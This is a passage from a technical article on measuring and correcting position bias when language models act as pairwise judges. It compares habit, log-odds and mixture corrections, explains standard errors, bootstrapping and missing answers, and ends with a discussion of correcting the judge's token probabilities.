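| a - b when the judge may answer "equal" | 0.60 | smaller, but above 0 | about 0 |

### Repeating the same question

It helps to check first whether the judge's answers are fixed or random, by showing it the same pair in the same order several times, because this affects how to read the other tests. Fixed answers always match. If the answers are independent draws at the rates in the running data, two of them match 79% of the time when the target is first (0.88² + 0.12²) and 60% of the time when it is second.

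*Language Model Council* (2024) describes a suitable design. Each judge answers ten times in each order, five times with the original prompt and five times with a trivially reworded one, at three temperatures. Matching every answer in one order with every answer in the other gives 100 comparisons per pair of responses. Low agreement in these comparisons can occur without position bias. For example, a judge that picks the target 58% of the time in both orders would agree with itself in only 51% of them. Agreement between orders should therefore be compared with the judge's agreement within a single order.

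Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, used repeated comparisons to estimate how often a judge is wrong when no correct answers are available. In Li's model, the judge picks the worse text at rate ε₊ when the better text comes first and at rate ε₋ when it comes second. If the target is the better text, these rates are 1 - a and 1 - b. Li merged the two verdicts on each pair into one score that doesn't record their order, so the scores can't show which rate is ε₊ and which is ε₋. Repeating the comparison more often in one order than in the other makes it possible to tell them apart. The first-choice rate f would have given their difference without repeats, since ε₋ - ε₊ = a - b = 2f - 1.

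To estimate the rates, Li scored each text by its wins minus its losses and looked for the error rates that would distort these scores as much as the judge had. When GPT-4.1 mini compared 100 short poems, the best fit was ε₊ = 0.155 and ε₋ = 0.100.

Other figures in the study suggest that this model does not fit the judge. The two error rates imply that 22% of verdicts flip when the order changes, but 39% did, probably because the flips were concentrated on poems of similar quality, where they barely disturb a ranking. The method also treats repeated answers as independent, but the number of flips varied by only about four across three runs of 4,950 pairs. Independent draws would typically move it by about 34. At Li's temperature of 0.1, the answers were almost fixed, so the repeats added little information. Li also suspects that they were not independent. The search stopped at error rates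 of 0.50, so it could not have described the judge in the running data, which rejects the target 72% of the time when the target comes second.

### Making the preference stronger

The habit and log-odds models differ most on easy choices. A constant habit keeps a - b at 0.60 however good the target is. With a constant position term of 1.47, a - b shrinks from 0.63 when θ = 0 to 0.34 when θ = 2 and 0.17 when θ = 3.

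The easiest version of this test puts a clearly better text in second place. A judge with a habit share of 0.60 can pick that text at most 40% of the time, while a log-odds judge picks it 82% of the time if θ = 3. In 20 independent trials, the expected number of picks is at most eight for the habit judge and about 16 for the log-odds judge.

Brocai and Becker (2026) come close to this test in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. They had six judges compare 200 school texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality, with every pair shown in both orders. They sorted the pairs by the difference in human ratings. Using human ratings avoids the circularity in the study of 15 judges, where the quality gap came from the judge's own verdicts.

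All of Gemma-3-4B's flips went to the first text, so its share of flips equals a - b. On the school texts, that share was 0.91 for the closest quarter of pairs and 0.54 for the quarter furthest apart. On the essays, it was 0.81 and 0.47. A constant habit would have produced the same share for close and distant pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 34% of close pairs and 4% of distant ones, and Gemma-3-12B flipped on 43% and 4%. Nearly all of these flips also went to the first text.

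The log-odds model can produce both of Gemma-3-4B's school-text figures with a position term of about 3.1, if the preference strength is near 0 on close pairs and 2.9 on distant ones. But a judge would also flip less on distant pairs if it used position only to settle ties, or if its habit weakened when the choice was clear. The results rule out a habit share that stays the same across pairs, but they don't show which correction is right for a set of equally close pairs.

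A constant position term can fail too. In the AI-AI bias data, position decided far more of Llama-3.1-70B's choices when it had written the product texts itself than when other models had. If the choices decided by position all went to the first text, the log-odds model gives similar preference strengths, about 1.8 for its own texts and 2.0 for the others, but position terms of about 2.8 and 1.2. Neither h nor β was constant across these texts, even though the judge and the products were the same.

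The bias may also depend on the question, the language and the type of text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports an average lean towards the first response of 0.20 for judgments of relevance and 0.06 for naturalness. By language, the lean was 0.20 to 0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, but only 0.07 to 0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The bias can even change direction. In Brocai and Becker's data, 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips went to the first text when it compared school texts, but only 3% did when it compared essays. A researcher who varies the strength of the preference should therefore keep the language, the question and the type of text the same.

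The log-odds correction is a better default than the habit correction with a single h if the gap shrinks on clear pairs, but the habit correction is better if the gap stays constant.

### Identical options and the chance to say "equal"

Showing the judge two copies of the same text measures position bias well, because the options don't differ in content. But this test hardly helps distinguish the habit model from the log-odds model, since they predict first-choice rates of 0.80 and 0.81. Telling those rates apart reliably would take more than 7,000 independent trials.

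The test is much better at detecting a pure tie-breaker, which would pick the first copy almost every time. A habit judge would pick the first copy in 20 consecutive trials only about 1% of the time.

This result is informative only if the judge's answers are random. With almost no randomness, a log-odds judge would also pick the first copy every time, so one could not tell from a first-choice rate near 1 whether position can override a real preference.

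A judge might also detect that the texts are identical and respond as it would to a trick question. A more natural comparison would use two different texts that the judge scores equally when it sees each one alone, although equal scores may hide a slight preference.

If a pure tie-breaker is allowed to answer "equal", it should do so on the 60% of pairs where it is undecided, and the order of the options should stop affecting its choices. A judge whose habit ignores the content would show the same position bias as before. A log-odds judge would probably call some close pairs equal and still lean towards the first option on others. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend giving human observers a third answer for a similar reason.

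The evidence suggests that, for at least some judges, position does more than break ties. In the 2023 test that allowed ties, GPT-4 still flipped its verdict on many pairs of similar answers when their order changed. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the first response in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second in both on 4.2%, and kept their verdict on 64.8%. In the remaining 16%, they presumably chose a response in one order and declared a tie in the other. If so, these judges often chose by position when they could have declared a tie. But a tie option changes the task, and some judges may declare ties so rarely that choosing a response doesn't show a real preference.

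### Changing the bias instead of the preference

Perception researchers tested the habit model's counterpart by keeping the stimulus the same and changing the observer's bias. The National Academies chapter on detection lists three ways to change the bias: giving different instructions, varying the proportion of trials with a signal, and varying the rewards for correct answers. The guessing formula's result changed with the bias, while d′ stayed the same. The curved plot of correct "yes" answers against false alarms became a straight line after a conversion to normal quantiles.

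The easiest way to tell which correction suits a language-model judge is to change the prompt until the first-choice rate is close to 0.50 in both directions, with few flips either way. The raw share then needs almost no correction, so it should be about 0.70 if the original preference rate was 0.70, and about 0.63 if it was 0.63. Telling these two values apart reliably takes roughly 340 independent trials. However, the new prompt may change the preference as well as the bias.

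The AI-AI bias data contain an accidental version of this test. Żatuchin found two runs from the same day in which GPT-3.5 compared GPT-4's film summaries with human ones. The first-choice rates were 0.11 and 0.49. Runs of that comparison had raw shares of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70. With balanced trials and a first-choice rate of 0.11, the raw share cannot exceed 0.61, so the 0.54 probably belongs to the biased run. The habit correction raises it to 0.68 and the log-odds correction to 0.61. The run with a first-choice rate of 0.49 has little net bias, so its raw share needs almost no correction. That share is 0.66 or 0.70, and either is closer to the habit result.

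This is weak evidence for the habit model. The difference could be sampling error, and GPT-3.5 gave between 22 and 142 unusable answers per run, which could have left the two orders unbalanced. But it shows that the perception results may not carry over to every judge.

Confidence ratings offer another way to get more than two rates. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, analysed data from four people who judged whether lines were short or long and rated their confidence. Each boundary between adjacent ratings can serve as the dividing line between "short" and "long", and each gives its own hit and false-alarm rates. The four-step scale in *Language Model Council*, from "first much better" to "second much better", would provide three dividing lines. In the log-odds model, all three should give the same θ. Kornbrot warns that sensitivity estimates from ratings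 often vary somewhat with the confidence level, although estimates from separate bias conditions usually do not.

Kornbrot also found that normal and logistic models fitted the data about equally well when each allowed the two stimuli to have different amounts of noise. Choosing between 0.62 and 0.63 would therefore be hard, but the choice makes little difference for these data.

Habit and additive bias can also occur together. When Linares and colleagues fitted a signal detection model to people's judgments of tilt, allowing for lapses (responses unrelated to what the person saw) improved 14 of 34 fits. A judge might likewise have an additive position bias in most trials and ignore the content in a few. A model of such a judge has at least three unknowns, so two preference rates cannot determine them.

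### A mixture model for crowd workers

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, developed a broader version of the habit model for paid online workers. Their model, factorBT, assumes that a worker answers from content with probability w and responds to irrelevant features, such as position, the rest of the time. With position as the only feature, the chance of choosing option i over option j when i comes first is

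w × σ(s_i - s_j) + (1 - w) × σ(ρ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)), s_i and s_j are the options' scores, and ρ is the worker's response to position. When i comes second, ρ changes sign. Let p be the content-based chance of choosing the target, and let c = σ(ρ) be the chance of picking the first option in the other trials. Then:

a = wp + (1 - w)c

b = wp + (1 - w)(1 - c)

If c = 1, this model is the habit model with h = 1 - w. In general it has three unknowns, w, p and c. Averaging the equations gives r - 1/2 = w(p - 1/2), and subtracting them gives a - b = (1 - w)(2c - 1).

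For the running data, the second result means that 1 - w must be at least 0.60, because 2c - 1 cannot exceed 1. So w is at most 0.40, and p is at least 0.50 + 0.08/0.40 = 0.70. The lowest value w can take is 0.16, where p = 1. The judge would then always choose the target when it responds to content, and pick the first option 86% of the time when it does not. The mixture therefore allows any preference rate from 0.70 to 1.00, and the habit correction gives the lowest of these.

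Narrowing this down takes many pairs and many judgments. Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on choices simulated from the model itself, with 100 workers making about 40 comparisons each. The estimated worker parameters that determine w correlated 0.81 with the true ones. The estimates of how workers responded to two irrelevant features correlated only 0.50 and 0.47 with the true values.

Bugakova and colleagues also used 13,856 real comparisons in which 624 workers decided which of two passages was harder to read. FactorBT ranked the passages more accurately than four other methods, including a linear model that adds a position effect for each worker. When they added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, up to one for every real worker, only factorBT remained stable.

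The result shows that a mixture can handle workers who ignore the task, but it is not a fair test of the log-odds model, because the simulated workers were built with a habit share of 1 and the additive competitor used a straight line instead of a log-odds curve. A log-odds model with a separate position term for each worker could also cancel out the influence of a worker who always picks the first passage, by giving that worker a very large term. In another test, half of the added workers always chose the first page of search results and half always chose the page from Yandex, the company that employed the researchers. In that test, a simpler method with no explicit model of bias was more stable than factorBT.

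### Predicting pairs the model has not seen

With a judge's choices on many pairs, a researcher can fit each model to some of the pairs and see which model better predicts the choices on the rest. The models no longer fit equally well, because one value of h or β has to work for every pair.

Suppose a judge with the biases in the running data chooses a new target 98% of the time when it comes first. The habit model predicts that the judge will choose it 0.98 - 0.60 = 38% of the time when it comes second. In the log-odds model, moving the target to second place lowers its log-odds by 2β, from 3.89 to 0.95, which gives 72%. A few dozen independent trials in the second order would usually be enough to distinguish between these predictions. Whole pairs should also be held out, not just individual trials, to test whether the bias is the same on new material.

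Liu and colleagues showed that a language model's choices can be predicted better with a log-odds position term than without one. They describe factorBT as related work but do not fit it. Li compared the error-rate model with a Bradley-Terry model containing a bias term and concluded that the error-rate model gave more coherent estimates. But Li chose the bias term by making the options' scores as close together or as far apart as possible, not by how well it predicted choices, and many of the estimates ended up at the edge of the permitted range.

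A log-odds model, a habit model and a mixture could be compared directly on existing data. Liu and colleagues worked with 65,208 released judgments from four data sets, and all three models could use the same training and test splits. Each judge would need its own fit, since one may have something close to a habit while another weighs position against content. *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests that even one fit per judge may be too simple. It reports significant position bias on 24 of 29 questions for both of its judges, yet GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on only 17 questions. Unless these leans are partly due to content, the direction of the bias varies by question, and a model with a single h or β would average over these differences.

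## When is a corrected rate too unreliable to use?

A corrected rate is too unreliable to use when it depends on only a few choices, or when the data violate one of the correction's assumptions. In the running example, correcting for position raises the standard error of the preference rate from 0.026 to 0.042 under the log-odds model and to 0.063 under the habit model. More trials reduce these errors, but they don't help when the pairs differ too much from one another, when answers go missing mainly in one order, or when the judge's bias changes from run to run.

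### How correction magnifies sampling error

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless trials would give, and its square is the variance. A rate p measured in n independent trials has variance p(1 - p)/n. The raw share is the average of a and b, so its variance is

[a(1 - a) + b(1 - b)]/(4n)

For the running data, this is (0.1056 + 0.2016)/440 = 0.0007, and the standard error is 0.026.

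The corrected shares are curved functions of a and b. The delta method approximates the curve by a straight line: it multiplies the variance of each rate by the square of the curve's slope in that rate, and adds the results. The habit formula is p = b/(1 - a + b). Its slope is b/(1 - a + b)² = 1.75 in a and (1 - a)/(1 - a + b)² = 0.75 in b, so its variance is

1.75² × 0.1056/110 + 0.75² × 0.2016/110 = 0.0040

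The standard error is the square root, 0.063.

For the log-odds correction, the variance of logit a is 1/[na(1 - a)], and the same formula applies to b. The preference strength θ is half the sum of the two logits, so its variance is a quarter of the sum of their variances, or 0.033. Its standard error is therefore 0.18. Multiplying by the slope of the logistic curve, 0.63 × 0.37, converts this standard error to 0.042 on the scale of shares.

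Correction magnifies both the estimated preference and its standard error. The raw share is 3.0 standard errors above 0.50, the habit-corrected share is 3.2 above it, and θ is 2.9 above zero. The evidence that the judge prefers the target is therefore about equally strong for all three, but the size of the preference is much less certain after correction. Measuring the habit-corrected share as precisely as the raw share would take 5.7 times as many trials.

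An interval of 1.96 standard errors on the log-odds scale, converted back to shares, runs from 0.54 to 0.71. The corresponding interval for the habit correction is 0.58 to 0.82. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

The errors grow quickly as f approaches 1. The table assumes 110 trials per order and a fixed preference rate of 0.63 for the log-odds correction and 0.70 for the habit correction.

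| First-choice rate (f) | Expected second picks | Error of raw share | Error of log-odds correction | Error of habit correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 66 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| 0.80 | 44 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| 0.90 | 22 | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.094 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.135 |

The raw share looks more precise as the bias grows, because a judge that nearly always picks the first option produces nearly the same raw share every time. The habit correction depends on the trials where the judge picks the second option, and its standard error is roughly √[p(1 - p)/m], where m is the number of those trials. If the judge picks the first option 99% of the time (f = 0.99), 220 trials would include only about two second picks, which is too few for any correction.

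### Counting items instead of trials

The trials in the running example are independent. But in most studies, each pair appears once in each order, and the two choices are related because they compare the same texts. If the target text in a pair is unusually good, it tends to win in both orders.

Suppose the data in the running example came from 110 different pairs, and the judge had fixed answers and flipped only toward the first option. The three standard errors would be 0.029, 0.047 and 0.069, about 10% larger than with independent trials.

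The difference grows when each pair appears many times. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) adjusts the required sample size with a standard formula, the design effect, which multiplies the variance by

1 + (m - 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. In the example above, m = 2 and ρ is about 0.22, so the variance rises by 22%. If the researcher had shown 22 pairs five times in each order, with the same correlation among all ten trials of a pair, the variance would be multiplied by 2.98, and the 220 trials would give only as much precision as 74 independent ones.

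A bootstrap by item avoids having to estimate ρ. The researcher draws items at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, keeping all of each item's trials in both orders. The researcher then recomputes a, b and the corrected share, and repeats this process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the corrected shares form the interval.

An item is whatever material the trials share, so it may cover more than one pair. In *What Proves You Wrong*, groups of six pairs shared the same four research proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) follow the same principle in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* and never count a reversed presentation as an independent observation.

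Liu and colleagues simulated several judges comparing the same two responses to each prompt, which makes their judgments dependent. The 95% intervals that allowed for this dependence contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 83% to 84% for intervals that treated the judgments as independent. When the statistical model left out position and the other biases, intervals that allowed for dependence contained the true rate only 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments. This fell to 36% with 10,000 judgments because the additional data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

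The bootstrap is also less reliable when some outcomes are rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items with 84 responses each. For one rare outcome, the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples, but a few resamples contained almost no cases and gave unstable standard errors. The p-value was 0.025 with the usual formula and 0.18 with the bootstrap.

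### When the judge never rejects the target in first place

Llama-3.1-70B's choices between human product descriptions and GPT-4's descriptions seem to include an empty cell, meaning an outcome that never occurred. Laurito and colleagues report 220 trials, no invalid answers and a first-choice rate of 73.18%, which is 161 first picks. With that many, the ceiling on Llama's raw share is 0.768. According to Żatuchin, all five judges chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time. The only whole number of trials that fits both figures, after rounding, is 169 out of 220. If both figures come from the same run, then

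a = (169 + 161 - 110)/220 = 1

b = (169 - 161 + 110)/220 = 59/110 = 0.54

Llama chose GPT-4's text in all 110 trials where that text came first and in 59 of the 110 where it came second. Because Llama never chose the human text when it came second, the habit formula gives a corrected share of 1.00. The delta method gives a standard error of exactly zero. A bootstrap has the same problem, because no resample can contain an outcome that is missing from the data.

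This certainty is unwarranted, because if the true value of a were 0.973, Llama would choose GPT-4's text in all 110 trials about once in every 20 repetitions of the experiment. With that value of a, the habit correction would give 0.95 and the log-odds correction 0.87.

The log-odds correction requires adding a constant to each of the four counts here. Adding 0.5 gives a corrected rate of 0.94, and adding 1 gives 0.92. The difference comes entirely from the researcher's choice of constant.

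In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) simulated two corrections used in perception experiments. One adds 0.5 to every count, even when none is zero. The other changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 - 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. The average estimate of sensitivity was always too low with the first rule. With the second, it could be too low or too high, and it was usually less accurate. Results for a log-odds measure were similar.

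Both rules performed worst when the observer strongly favoured one answer, which corresponds to a strong position bias. When the true d′ was 1 and the observer said "yes" on 95% of trials without a signal, the second rule gave an average d′ of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. Both rules give Llama a corrected share of 0.94, but their agreement doesn't show that this figure is accurate. It would be safer to report that the share is probably above 0.87 and that the data don't provide a useful upper limit.

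The same problem arises when a researcher fits many items together. Cai and colleagues point out that a design that can in principle separate preference from position can still produce infinite estimates. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, recommend a weak prior, which pulls extreme estimates slightly towards zero. This makes the estimates finite, but the prior then determines how large the most extreme ones are. Hautus preferred to collect confidence ratings, which leave fewer rates at 0 or 1.

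### When pairs differ too much to pool

A pooled correction can make the estimate worse when the judge prefers the target on some pairs and the other option on others. Suppose the log-odds model is exactly right, the position term is 1.47 as in the running data, and the preference strength is 3 for half the pairs and -1 for the other half.

| Pairs | Rate without position bias | Target first (a) | Target second (b) | Raw share |
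|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| θ = -1 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| All pairs | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Position bias pulls both kinds of pair towards 0.50. It lowers the strong preference by only 5 points, because a rate near 1 has little room to move, and raises the weaker one by 8 points. The average therefore rises from 0.61 to 0.63. A correction based only on the pooled rates works as if the bias had lowered the average, so it raises the estimate further, to 0.65 with the log-odds correction and 0.69 with the habit correction.

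The raw share can even favor the wrong option. If the judge has a preference strength of 4 on 40% of pairs and -1.8 on the other 60%, it would choose the target 48% of the time without position bias, but the raw share is 52%. Position bias never reverses the preference on a single pair, but it can reverse the average over pairs with opposite preferences.

Fitting each pair separately solves the problem if there are enough trials. The fits recover strengths of 3 and -1, which convert to shares of 0.95 and 0.27, with an average of 0.61. Averaging the strengths before converting them would instead give θ = 1, or a share of 0.73.

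With one trial per order, each pair supplies two choices and adds an unknown of its own. Xu and colleagues connect this kind of model to the incidental-parameter problem, in which the number of unknowns grows with the data, so that adding pairs doesn't remove the error. The position term can still be estimated by comparing the two orders within each pair. If the answers are independent draws, a pair flips towards first place with probability a(1 - b) and towards second place with probability (1 - a)b. The ratio of these is e^(2β), whatever the pair's preference, so

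β = ½ ln(flips to first/flips to second)

Liu and colleagues used a version of this method to estimate their judges' position terms. The method gives a sound estimate of β for mixed pairs, but estimating the average preference rate still requires repeated trials or an assumption about how preferences vary.

Li and Ding show that averages over unlike items can mislead. They studied judges that accept or reject 30 research proposals in one prompt, where each verdict depends partly on the previous one. In a simulation, two groups of 15 proposals had the same average quality on the log-odds scale, but quality varied much more in one group. A test that compared average acceptance rates found a difference between the groups in 18% of simulations with 30 ratings per proposal and in 55% with 150. A standard test based on a model with a separate quality for each proposal found a difference in only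 4% to 6%.

These results are false positives only if the question is about average log-odds. The two groups would have different acceptance rates even with an unbiased judge, because the logistic curve is nonlinear. Averaging shares is the right way to estimate how often a judge would choose the target, but averaging log-odds may be better for comparing underlying quality.

### When the bias depends on the texts or the order is uneven

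Using a first-choice rate measured on other texts can make the corrected share badly wrong. Llama-3.1-70B's first-choice rate was 0.73 with GPT-4's product descriptions but 0.92 in a run with Mixtral's, which implies habit shares of 0.46 and 0.85. Correcting the GPT-4 data with the habit share of 0.85 gives a corrected share of 2.2, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1.

The log-odds model may work better here. With Llama as the judge, its position term is 2.3 to 2.6 for GPT-4's texts, depending on the added count, and at least 2.5 for Mixtral's. Both are close to the earlier estimate of 2.8 for Llama's own texts. Żatuchin reports that position decided only 26% of pairs, but this figure appears to describe other judges reading Llama's texts, since each row of his matrices contains one model's writing. It is therefore not evidence that Llama's position term depends on which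 model wrote the texts.

If the position term depends on the text of the options, more trials won't reveal the resulting error. Suppose being listed first adds 1.6 to the target's log-odds of being chosen but only 1.3 to the other option's. The estimate of θ is then too high by 0.15. With 110 trials per order, this bias is smaller than one standard error. With 1,100, the standard error falls to 0.06, and the confidence interval will usually exclude the true value.

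An overall rate can appear balanced even though position effects vary from item to item. GPT-OSS-120B was the least biased of the judges that graded on a scale, but its top-ranked candidate still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts when the scores were reordered. Xu and colleagues attribute these changes to such item-level effects.

The order can also be unbalanced within each comparison even when the totals for the two positions are equal, as Liu and colleagues warn. In the example with mixed pairs, suppose the target always comes first on the pairs with θ = 3 and always second on those with θ = -1. It still comes first in half of all trials, but the measured a is 0.99 and the measured b is 0.08. The true rate is still 0.61, while the raw share is 0.53, the log-odds correction gives 0.73 and the habit correction gives 0.87.

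### Missing answers and unstable runs

Invalid answers can unbalance a design that started out balanced. Żatuchin lists three runs in which GPT-3.5 chose between film summaries by GPT-4 and by people, with 500 trials in each:

| Invalid answers | Raw share among valid answers |
|---|---|
| 22 | 0.54 |
| 94 | 0.66 |
| 142 | 0.70 |

The two same-day runs of this comparison had first-choice rates of 0.49 and 0.11. Laurito and colleagues list 22 invalid answers beside a rate of 49.26%, so 0.49 appears to belong to the run with a raw share of 0.54. The rate of 0.11 must then belong to one of the other two runs, but both have raw shares above 0.61, the highest share possible at that rate when each option comes first equally often.

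Missing answers can explain the contradiction. At least about 70% of them must have come from trials in which GPT-4's summary was first. The remaining trials then too often had it second, the position GPT-3.5 favoured in that run. Putting 0.66 and 0.11 into the habit formula gives a corrected rate of 1.23, which is impossible because a rate cannot exceed 1. These runs therefore do not support the habit correction, although they would seem to if 0.54 belonged to the biased run.

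Computing a and b separately within each order corrects the imbalance between orders, but not the bias that arises if invalid answers are related to the judge's preference. In the run with 142 invalid answers, the judge chose GPT-4's summary in about 251 of the 358 valid trials. The summary's share of all 500 trials could be between 0.50 and 0.79, depending on what the judge would have chosen in the other 142. Laurito and colleagues accepted up to about 30% invalid answers and made more comparisons to compensate, which reduces sampling error but does not narrow this range.

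Usami and colleagues are much stricter. They excluded any judge with more than 1% invalid output, including one that had picked the correct answer 98% of the time. In their main test of ability, they count an invalid answer as a failure. For a preference rate, there is no reason to count an invalid answer against either option, so it is better to report the range of possible rates.

The two same-day first-choice rates differ by more than ten standard errors, so chance cannot explain the gap. Such large changes seem uncommon. Across 29 combinations of judge and writer with more than one run, Żatuchin found a median spread of only 0.012 in the raw shares. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), which used Gemini-3-pro to compare edited videos, found that any two of three runs agreed on 83% to 87% of verdicts. High agreement suggests that verdicts are stable, but it also means a second run adds little new information,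 so counting its trials as independent would make the standard error too small.

Resampling items does not account for changes between runs. When Żatuchin tested whether models prefer their own writing, the effect was 3.9 standard errors from zero in a regression with errors clustered by item. However, the preference rates for different combinations of judge and writer varied four times as much as expected from chance in individual trials. A test that treated each combination as one observation gave a p-value of 0.14. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the whole experiment on another day and compare the values of a and b between runs.

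### When the raw share is closer to the truth

Some researchers prefer not to correct at all. For *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, Neri (2018) collected 614,050 trials in which people chose which of two patterns contained a target. He estimated the noise in their perception with and without a term for favouring one side or interval, and reported the estimates without it because they tended to be "more robust". The model without the term had fewer quantities to fit, and his conclusions were the same either way. But his observers had little bias on average, so his reasoning does not apply to a judge with a first-choice rate of 0.80.

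The table compares the methods on the running example's data by their typical error, which combines the standard error with the systematic error from using the wrong formula. Each row assumes a different account of how the judge chooses.

| True account and preference rate | Raw share | Log-odds correction | Habit correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only breaks ties, 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
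| Position adds to log-odds, 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Position is a habit, 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The habit correction is worse than no correction unless the position bias really is a habit. The log-odds correction is never the worst of the three, so it is the safest choice when the researcher has not tested the judge. But with fewer than about 50 trials per order, its typical error would be larger than the raw share's, even if the log-odds model were exactly right.

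## Can the judge's probabilities be corrected instead of its choices?

The judge's probabilities can be corrected if the service that runs the judge reveals them. Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the answer is just "A" or "B", those probabilities show how close the choice was. A judge that gives the first option 51% and one that gives it 99% both answer "A", but only the first judge's choice was close. The probabilities can therefore reveal a preference even in a judge that picks the first option every time. They still contain position bias, so the researcher has to make an assumption about how position and content combine.

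### Reading a preference from one call

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, set out the method for judges that compare two texts. They asked which of two summaries was better on some criterion, "Summary A" or "Summary B", and calculated the probability of the first as

p = P("Summary A")/[P("Summary A") + P("Summary B")]

The division ignores every other reply the model might give. This is harmless when the two labels have nearly all the probability. If they have only 2% and 1%, p is still 0.67, although the model would almost always write something else.

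Suppose the running data came from a single pair, and each answer was a random draw from the judge's probabilities. Reading those probabilities would give a = 0.88 and b = 0.28 from two calls, one in each order, instead of 220 trials. At temperature 0, the same judge would pick the first option every time, because it gives that option 88% in one order and 72% in the other. Its choices wouldn't show which text it prefers, but the 16-point difference between those probabilities would. Reading the probabilities removes the sampling error for each pair but not the variation between pairs, so a preference rate for a whole kind of text still needs many pairs.

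### One pair under three corrections

If the judge gives the first position a probability of 0.95 when the target is there and 0.70 when the other option is there, the target's probabilities in the two orders are 0.95 and 0.30. The judge's most likely answer is whichever option is in the first position, so a swap-consistency filter would discard the pair.

Averaging the two probabilities gives (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625. This is the raw share calculated from probabilities instead of counts, so position bias still pulls it towards 0.50, as Cai and colleagues showed for averaged choices.

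Averaging the log-odds assumes that position adds a constant amount to them. The average is (2.94 - 0.85)/2 = 1.05, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74.

The third method, from Liusie and colleagues, multiplies the odds of the first position by a weight α:

p′ = αp/[αp + (1 - p)]

The researcher adjusts α until the judge picks each position equally often across a balanced set of comparisons. Moving the decision threshold instead gives the same result, with the judge picking the first option only when the uncorrected p exceeds τ = 1/(1 + α). A judge that favours the first option needs a threshold above 0.50.

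For this pair alone, any threshold between 0.70 and 0.95 gives each position one win, because the first option wins at 0.95 and loses at 0.70. The target therefore wins in both orders. The middle of that range on the log-odds scale is τ = 0.87, where α = 0.15. With that weight, the target's probability is 0.74 in both orders, the same as averaging the log-odds gives.

| Method | Target first | Target second | Result |
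|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer in each order | target wins | other option wins | tie |
| Average of probabilities | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| Average of log-odds | 2.94 | -0.85 | 0.74 |
| Threshold between 0.70 and 0.95 | target wins | target wins | target wins |

The two averages always give the same winner: whichever text gets the higher probability when it comes first. They differ only in the size of the preference. Applying the habit formula to the same two numbers gives 0.30/0.35 = 0.86. Exact probabilities are no better than exact rates for determining which formula is right.

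### What equal positions assume

In practice, the threshold comes from a whole set of pairs, so it may not suit every pair. In the example pair, the judge would still pick the first option in both orders with a threshold of 0.60, and would pick the second option in both orders with a threshold of 0.97.

If position adds the same amount β to the log-odds in every pair, the method works exactly. The first position's log-odds are β + θ in one order and β - θ in the other, one on each side of β. Half of all the values in a balanced set therefore lie above β, so equalising the positions sets the threshold at β, and every pair with a preference gets the same winner in both orders. If any pairs still flip after the correction, the effect of position must vary from pair to pair.

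The set has to be balanced, with the target first in half the pairs. Suppose an unbiased judge prefers the target on 70% of pairs, and the target always comes first. The judge then picks the first option 70% of the time because of its content. Raising the threshold until both positions win equally often would cut the target's win rate to 50% and erase a real preference.

Applying a threshold to the probabilities also measures something different from averaging them. If an unbiased judge gives the target a probability of 0.60 on every pair, the average is 0.60, but the target wins 100% of the pairs. The average is how often the judge would choose the target if it sampled its answers from its probabilities, while the share of wins is how often it would choose the target at temperature 0. Anyone who reports either figure should state which one it is.

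### How much the probabilities add

Liusie and colleagues tested the threshold on news summaries that people had rated. FlanT5-11B picked the first summary only 13% to 26% of the time, depending on the prompt and the criterion. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy on individual comparisons by 4 to 6 percentage points, for example from 70.3% to 76.7% for factual consistency. FlanT5-3B, which picked the first summary 37% to 47% of the time, gained about one point at most. (The bias figures label FlanT5-11B as "7B", but the study tested no FlanT5 model of that size.)

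Correcting the choices alone can also help a biased judge, but the gains can be small. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had language models compare student essays and converted the results into scores. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. An essay won only if the judge picked it in both orders, and every other result counted as a tie. The table shows how well the scores agreed with human ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. TOEFL11 contains essays by non-native speakers of English, and ASAP contains essays by school students.

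| Judge and essays | Verdicts that changed with the order | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TOEFL11 | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Mistral-7B, ASAP | 42.8% | 0.611 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ASAP | 13.8% | 0.633 | 0.630 |

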